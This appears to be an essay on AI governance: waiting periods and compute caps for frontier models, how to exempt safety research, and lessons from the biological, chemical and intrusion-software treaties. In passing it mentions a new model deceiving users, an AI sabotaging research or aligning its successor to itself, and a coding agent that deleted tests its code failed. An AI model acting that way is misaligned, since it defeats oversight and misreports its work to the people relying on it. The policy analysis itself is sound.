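A waiting period would slow the research too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation to stop AI from improving itself without human control. He suggests that for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a significantly more capable new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". An agency could extend this period. The restriction depends on the purpose of the work, so a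 company could presumably use its new model for alignment work immediately.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Tech Trenches, it bans using the new model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but exempts alignment, security and safety work. Companies might find it hard to agree on a common wait by themselves. Holland & Knight warn that American competition law could treat such a deal as rivals restricting output.

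Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), explains why safety researchers would want the newest models. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Today's models do show such problems, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company use a new model only for safety testing, and not as a researcher, until a set number of days after it files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, so the company can't swap in another version unnoticed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

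Under annawang's rule, people could test whether the new model deceives its users, but they couldn't have the model write training data meant to make its successor less deceptive. Anthropic's exemption apparently allows both. If the new model has a hidden flaw, alignment research is a particularly bad first job for it. The AI Futures Project sees waiting periods as useful partly because they delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. A broad exemption for safety research gives up some of this advantage. The group would still ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its own proposed nine-month wait, unless companies could exploit the exemptions too easily.

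### How much delay a wait would cause

A company doesn't stop work during a waiting period, because it can carry on with its previous model. What it loses depends on how much faster the new model would have made the research:

delay = length of wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If the new model makes research 25 per cent faster, a 60-day wait delays the company by 60 × (1 − 1/1.25), or 12 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by less than three. If the new model makes research three times as fast, the 60-day wait delays the company by 40 days. Waiting periods therefore cause the longest delays when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is when people worried about losing control would want them. Safety researchers exempt from the wait benefit from the new model at once. With the 25 per cent speed-up, they do 75 days of work at the old pace during the 60-day wait, while capability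 researchers do 60.

The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used it to estimate the effects of Amodei's proposals, and two of his colleagues made a rough estimate for a limit on computing power:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
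| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capability research | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

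Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks the one for the pre-training delay is slightly too low. For the 60 to 90 day wait, he generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the estimates come from a group that wants AI development to slow down, and they depend on its assumptions about how quickly AI can automate research. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

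Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Among less drastic measures, he prefers the cap to Amodei's plan to block models that lack adequate safeguards. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an imaginary company that cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64 to 19 per cent. The company raises the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 per cent. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

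A compute cap may also restrain research less than it seems to. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power used to develop each. Among those that used significant resources, the requirement doubled each year, so a fixed cap would block more such research over time. But Barnett was doubtful about what caps could achieve alone. Carlsmith adds that algorithmic research can be hard to monitor.

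The Institute for Progress would hold such measures in reserve until AI research crossed one of its thresholds. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that this is because they aren't certain the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms.

### How an auditor would tell exempt work from the rest

Suppose a company's new model trains a coding agent not to cheat. The agent used to delete any test that its programs failed, and now it repairs the programs. This is alignment work, because the agent now does what its users intended. It is also capability work, because the agent has become a better programmer, and the company could use it to write code for the next model.

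Anthropic's rule, as Tech Trenches describes it, depends on what the research is aimed at, so this project would probably be exempt. Larsen and Dean would count it against the cap. They classify all work with any positive effect on capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that there are many edge cases. The two tests would sort other jobs like this:

| Job for the new model | Judged by aim | Judged by effect |
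|---|---|---|
| Looking for signs of deception in a finished model | Exempt | Exempt |
| Training a coding agent not to cheat | Exempt | Restricted |
| Speeding up safety-testing software that training also uses | Exempt | Restricted |
| Repairing the company's own network | Exempt | Exempt |
| Writing practice problems to make the next model better at mathematics | Restricted | Restricted |

Judging research by its effect leaves less room for excuses, but it would slow some valuable alignment research. That research would be protected if the test were its aim, though some capability gains would also get through. Under a cap on capability research, a company could still run the cheating experiment by giving up some other capability research. Under a waiting period, an auditor who judged by effect would delay the experiment.

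The auditor needs records to apply either test. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and with which model, and whether the results feed into training. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs, and an independent auditor would verify the totals. Lifland notes that the auditor would also have to check that no chips were missing from the log. A company could otherwise run the forbidden work on unlogged chips.

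A waiting period needs further checks. A company might release its new model to an outside customer, have the customer use it for AI research, and bring back the results. It could also do its research with a rival's newest model, so the auditor would have to look beyond one company's chips.

Logs are much better at tracking files than ideas. If an alignment team writes a faster training program and a capability team starts using it, the auditor can find the same code in both places. But if an alignment researcher notices that a certain mixture of data makes training more efficient, she can mention it to a colleague at lunch without either of them breaking a rule about what each model may do.

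The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and doubts that regulators could separate the two, partly because companies know much more about the work than regulators do. It suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. If a company used this share to build a better model, it would pay for the research, and publication would give its competitors the benefit. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capability research, and might later rise to 25 per cent.

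Publication has drawbacks too. Companies might keep their best training methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to real models. Publishing all defensive work could be dangerous, because a list of unpatched flaws or a successful jailbreak would help attackers immediately.

Publication also doesn't stop safety research from advancing capability. In one illustration, the group imagines companies that use 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, 25 per cent for published safety research and 5 per cent for capability research. It assumes that the safety research advances capability as much as another 5 per cent spent directly would:

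effective capability research = 5% + 5% = 10%

On this assumption, half of the effective capability research would come from the safety share. If the companies instead spent 50 per cent directly on capability, the same spillover would account for only about a tenth of the total. The success of a stricter limit on capability research therefore depends more on what happens inside the exemption. The spillover of 5 per cent is a guess, so measuring it would be more useful than arguing over the definition of safety research. The group suggests auditors could estimate how much a company would gain from using the capability insights it found, and adjust the safety minimum accordingly.

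Auditors can do this only if companies let them see the work. Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and practices, but thezvi complains that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei's essay reportedly suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone checks Anthropic's 14 days or publishes a log of them.

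Regulators could judge the finished model instead of classifying the research, and require a company to convince outside auditors that its model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects commercial pressure to turn the process into "a sort of safetywashing", in which companies continue much as before but with official approval. Thieves could also steal a company's discoveries even if it never deployed the model.

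Defensive work outside AI research is easier to exempt. If an agent patches a hospital's software, that work does little to improve the next frontier model unless the company trains on the agent's code or the record of its work. An auditor with a complete log could check whether it had. The agent would still have to be good at finding flaws, so a safe exemption would also have to limit who could use it and whose software it could examine.

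## What earlier exemptions for defensive work show

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a study of why rivals manage to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and argued that agreements depend heavily on two features of the technology, which they call distinguishability and integration. They later applied these ideas to AI in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

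Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When the two uses look alike, states have to watch each other more closely to detect cheating.

Integration, meaning how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, affects how much an inspector learns by accident. An inspector looking for banned drones at a factory may also see how the permitted ones work and the company's trade secrets. Few governments want a rival to know these things.

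| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since about 1970) | Agreement is possible if inspectors see little (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement is possible if inspectors see a lot (nuclear material) | A "dead zone", where states need close inspection but can't afford to allow it (cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology) |

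Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting their missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets still stood in the open. The two governments could then agree on limits without inspections, because the difference was visible in satellite images.

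Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone, but they think governments could make military AI easier to recognise, for instance by requiring it to run on separate hardware or carry a digital watermark. This would help only with systems a state admits to having, since a state would not watermark a secret one.

The framework compares military uses with civilian ones. An exemption for defence requires inspectors to tell defensive work from offensive work, which can be even harder than telling military uses from civilian ones, because one military laboratory may do both defensive and offensive work.

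### Biological weapons: an exemption by purpose

According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, also bans developing and keeping them. But countries still needed to make vaccines and test protective equipment, so Article I, in the text published by NTI, bans only agents and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

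The convention doesn't specify how much is justified, and it has no inspectors. A fixed limit would have been of little use anyway, because living organisms multiply.

The Soviet Union broke the convention from the start. It built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat's institutes did some civilian work, which made this cover story more convincing. In 1979 an accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a programme but had no right to inspect. They learned how large it was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. When American and British experts visited some of the institutes in 1991, their hosts still called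 the work defensive.

Ten years later the United States had to defend secret projects of its own. On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed that American researchers had imitated the main steps a state or terrorist would take to build a biological arsenal. Officials said they wanted to understand the threat. One agency feared that a germ bomb was for sale on the international market, tried and failed to buy one, and then built a model of it. Intelligence officials said the model had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon (Arms Control Association, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

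The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said the convention allowed purely defensive work, including research on small quantities of an agent, according to the briefing transcript in FAS's *September 2001 News* (2001). That defense fits agents better than it fits the model bomb, because the exemption for protective purposes applies to agents and toxins. A separate clause bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", so the model's legality depended on whether its makers had "designed" it for that. The United States had earlier argued that the clause should cover only equipment whose design shows that it was intended for a banned use or could have no other. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that few items would meet such criteria.

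The American argument closely resembles the case for penetration testing and may well have been sincere. But Soviet officials had also called their work defensive, and other governments could not check either claim. Enemark asks in *United States biodefense, international law and the problem of intent* whether such "threat assessment" projects could make biological attacks more likely.

Inspections might have helped to show whether the work was defensive. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, shortly before the projects became public. Clarke denied that keeping the projects secret was a reason. Her main complaint about the protocol was that "it would make it very hard to do biodefense", so a wish to protect defensive work contributed to the rejection.

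### Chemical weapons: limits, declared sites and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also permits protective work, but its verification rules limit the amounts of chemicals and where they can be made. A country may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for all permitted purposes combined. It has to make most of them at a single declared facility, whose reaction vessels may have a total volume of no more than 500 litres. One other approved site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.

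Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a medical or research laboratory may make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year without declaring them. A laboratory working on protection must declare any amount, so small-scale defensive work gets closer scrutiny than medical work of the same size. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared facilities to check stocks and records.

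The limit works because defenders need far less than attackers do. Testing gas masks requires only very small quantities, whereas Russia declared a stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes when it joined the treaty. A country that stays within its one tonne cannot fight a chemical war, so inspectors don't have to judge its intentions.

An agreement on chemical inspections was possible, even though chemistry is important to many industries and Vaynman and Volpe's framework might therefore lead one to expect companies to block them. Chemical companies did worry about trade secrets, and they pressed for limits on what inspectors could see. But armed forces used chemical weapons for only a few purposes, and governments had little else to hide at the sites, so an agreement could protect the companies' secrets.

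The OPCW confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria's declaration was incomplete when it joined in 2013, and its forces used chemical weapons again. The one-tonne limit also allows far more than an assassin needs. In 2018 attackers used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and Britain blamed Russia. The convention already banned using any poison this way, but the agent was not on the list of chemicals that members had to declare. Members added its chemical family to the list in 2019.

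### Intrusion software: an exemption added afterwards

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its 41 members agreed to require licences for exporting systems that deliver or control "intrusion software", and technology for developing it. They wanted to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

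The American government proposed rules to carry this out in May 2015. Companies and civil-society groups sent in a large number of objections, according to *Cyber surveillance* (2018), an article in the export-control journal WorldECR. Many warned that the rules would discourage research into software flaws everywhere. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition also covered defensive programs that alter other software while it runs, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. An American researcher might have needed a licence to send a German company a working demonstration of a flaw in its own product. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal.

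Some of the people who had objected then helped to negotiate new wording. In December 2017 the members defined "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", as The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reported. They also exempted both. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, told CyberScoop that people doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence.

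The new wording exempted people who share information about a flaw or an attack with those responsible for dealing with it, without trying to separate defensive exploits from offensive ones. The exemption therefore depends on who receives the information, which an official can at least ask about. A demonstration sent to the software's maker is exempt, but the same demonstration sold to a foreign police force may need a licence.

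The United States adopted the control, with these exemptions, only in 2021. The American rule also broadly authorises exports for legitimate network testing, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The rule is so complex that officials had to publish a long guide, BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). A large security company can pay someone to read it, but a researcher working alone might decide not to report a flaw they find.

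Wassenaar controls also generally don't apply to software that anyone may download. That exempts the free version of Metasploit, but it would presumably have exempted ARTEX too while its developer was giving it away.

### Could the same conditions work for AI?

The chemical exemption has been the most workable of the three because a small protective facility looks different from a weapons plant, and inspectors can measure that difference against a fixed limit and check it at known sites. The only visible difference the Wassenaar members found was in who receives the information. The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention based their exemption on purpose alone, as Anthropic did when it exempted safety research from its 14-day wait.

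Different uses of AI are hard to tell apart from outside a data centre. The Perry World House volume doubts that external signs alone could show whether someone is using computing power for civilian or military purposes, or for authorised or unauthorised ones. Inspectors who saw the code and data could easily tell a protein model from a chatbot. They could also see whether a genome model had been trained on data from human viruses, so an exemption for biological models would have a fairly clear boundary.

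Tools for finding software flaws have no such boundary. Governments could copy the Wassenaar solution and exempt such a tool only when it searches code with the owner's permission and reports what it finds to the maintainers. But a researcher who discloses a flaw reveals only that flaw, while someone who obtains the AI model can use it to find many more. The user can also switch from defence to attack by changing the instructions, without building or buying anything an inspector might notice.

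A measurable limit is easier to set for large training runs because they need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI like a weapon that governments can count and cap. It considers AI a general-purpose technology and sees the contest as one over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a good objection to a treaty covering everything people do with AI, but a weaker one to a frontier pause, because inspectors can count chips and visit the factories that make them.

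A tonne of nerve agent is also no deadlier than it was in 1997, whereas the same amount of training computation produces a more capable model each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than before. The chemical treaty's members also had to update their list, but they did so only after an attack, and AI regulators would have to act much faster.

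Governments may also bargain the limit away. Gupta and Reddie point out that the United States issued sweeping controls on chips and models in January 2025, announced within four months that it would rescind them, and later approved sales of powerful chips to selected customers in China. They blame this partly on the lack of an agreed definition of the harm the controls were meant to prevent. By contrast, the chemical limit applies to listed poisons, so a government would find it hard to defend raising it as good for business.

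A compute limit would help stop developers from using an exemption for narrow AI to build a frontier model in secret. It would do little about dangerous models small enough to stay under the limit.

Declared sites would be less useful for AI than they are for chemicals, because people can copy a model. If someone removes a kilogram of nerve agent from a declared facility, an inspector who checks the stock may notice the loss. If someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place and the inspector would find nothing missing.

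Even so, a declared site could work for a large model that never has to leave it. The secure facilities that Bloomfield and colleagues describe for dangerous biological data are similar to the chemical treaty's single small facility. Some defensive cyber tools are harder to confine, because a tool that responds to break-ins has to run on the network it protects, such as a hospital's or power company's.

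Vaynman and Volpe consider **inspection** the most difficult condition for AI. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to an AI company could reveal its training methods and data, and perhaps how the armed forces use its models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that better analysis makes inspection more effective but also more revealing. For example, records meant to show only whether a company obeyed a limit could, over months, also show how often it runs experiments and when its chips fail. A government that fears this will restrict access, and its rival, now less certain, will ask for more.

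Daley's remedy is to design checks that separate evidence of compliance from other information, and to let the inspected side verify what the inspectors took away. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of that other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work against a hostile state.

Biological models may be the easiest of the three kinds to inspect. Like chemistry, they have many commercial uses and few known military ones, so the main secrets would belong to drug companies, and the chemical treaty suggests that governments can protect those. Flaw-finding models are probably the hardest, because intelligence agencies want them for attack, and an inspector who saw a log of what a defensive model found in a country's networks would learn where to break in. Narrow AI as a whole is too varied for one answer, since it includes both weather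 models and targeting systems.

### Is an imperfect exemption worth having?

No exemption for defensive AI would meet all these conditions, but a poor one might still be better than a total ban or no limit. A total ban would stop honest defenders more reliably than it would stop attackers. With no limit, nobody would have to spend resources on hiding their work. The history of biological weapons gives this argument some support. The exemption for peaceful work gave the Soviet programme a cover story, but the Soviet Union could have hidden it in the pharmaceutical industry even without the exemption. The Perry World House volume suggests that norms against biological weapons have at least slowed their spread to smaller states and terrorists.

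States have accepted imperfect checks before. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, notes that they have sometimes held back from using particular weapons even in total war. Disputes over how much uncertainty to accept can also ruin an agreement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Later that year the two countries signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

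How good the checks have to be depends on how long it takes to cheat. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret training run. If the run takes five months, about as long as Fithian estimated for Astra, then:

chance of catching it before it finishes = 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If someone instead spends a week training an existing model to attack, the chance of detecting it is only about 8 per cent. The same inspectors could therefore be good enough to enforce a frontier pause but nearly useless for policing the small models exempt from it. Speed matters because, as Daley warns, inspectors who discover a run after someone has copied the model learn what happened too late to warn anyone.

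Whether an exemption is worth the risk also depends on how much a successful cheat would gain. Vaynman and Volpe think an agreement on AI is possible only if secret advantages would be small and short-lived. A criminal who misused an exempt malware tool might rob some banks before defenders caught up, and most governments would probably accept that risk in return for better defences. But if a company used an exemption for "defensive research" to build the system that Scher and colleagues fear, the treaty would have failed even if it had caught the previous nine attempts.
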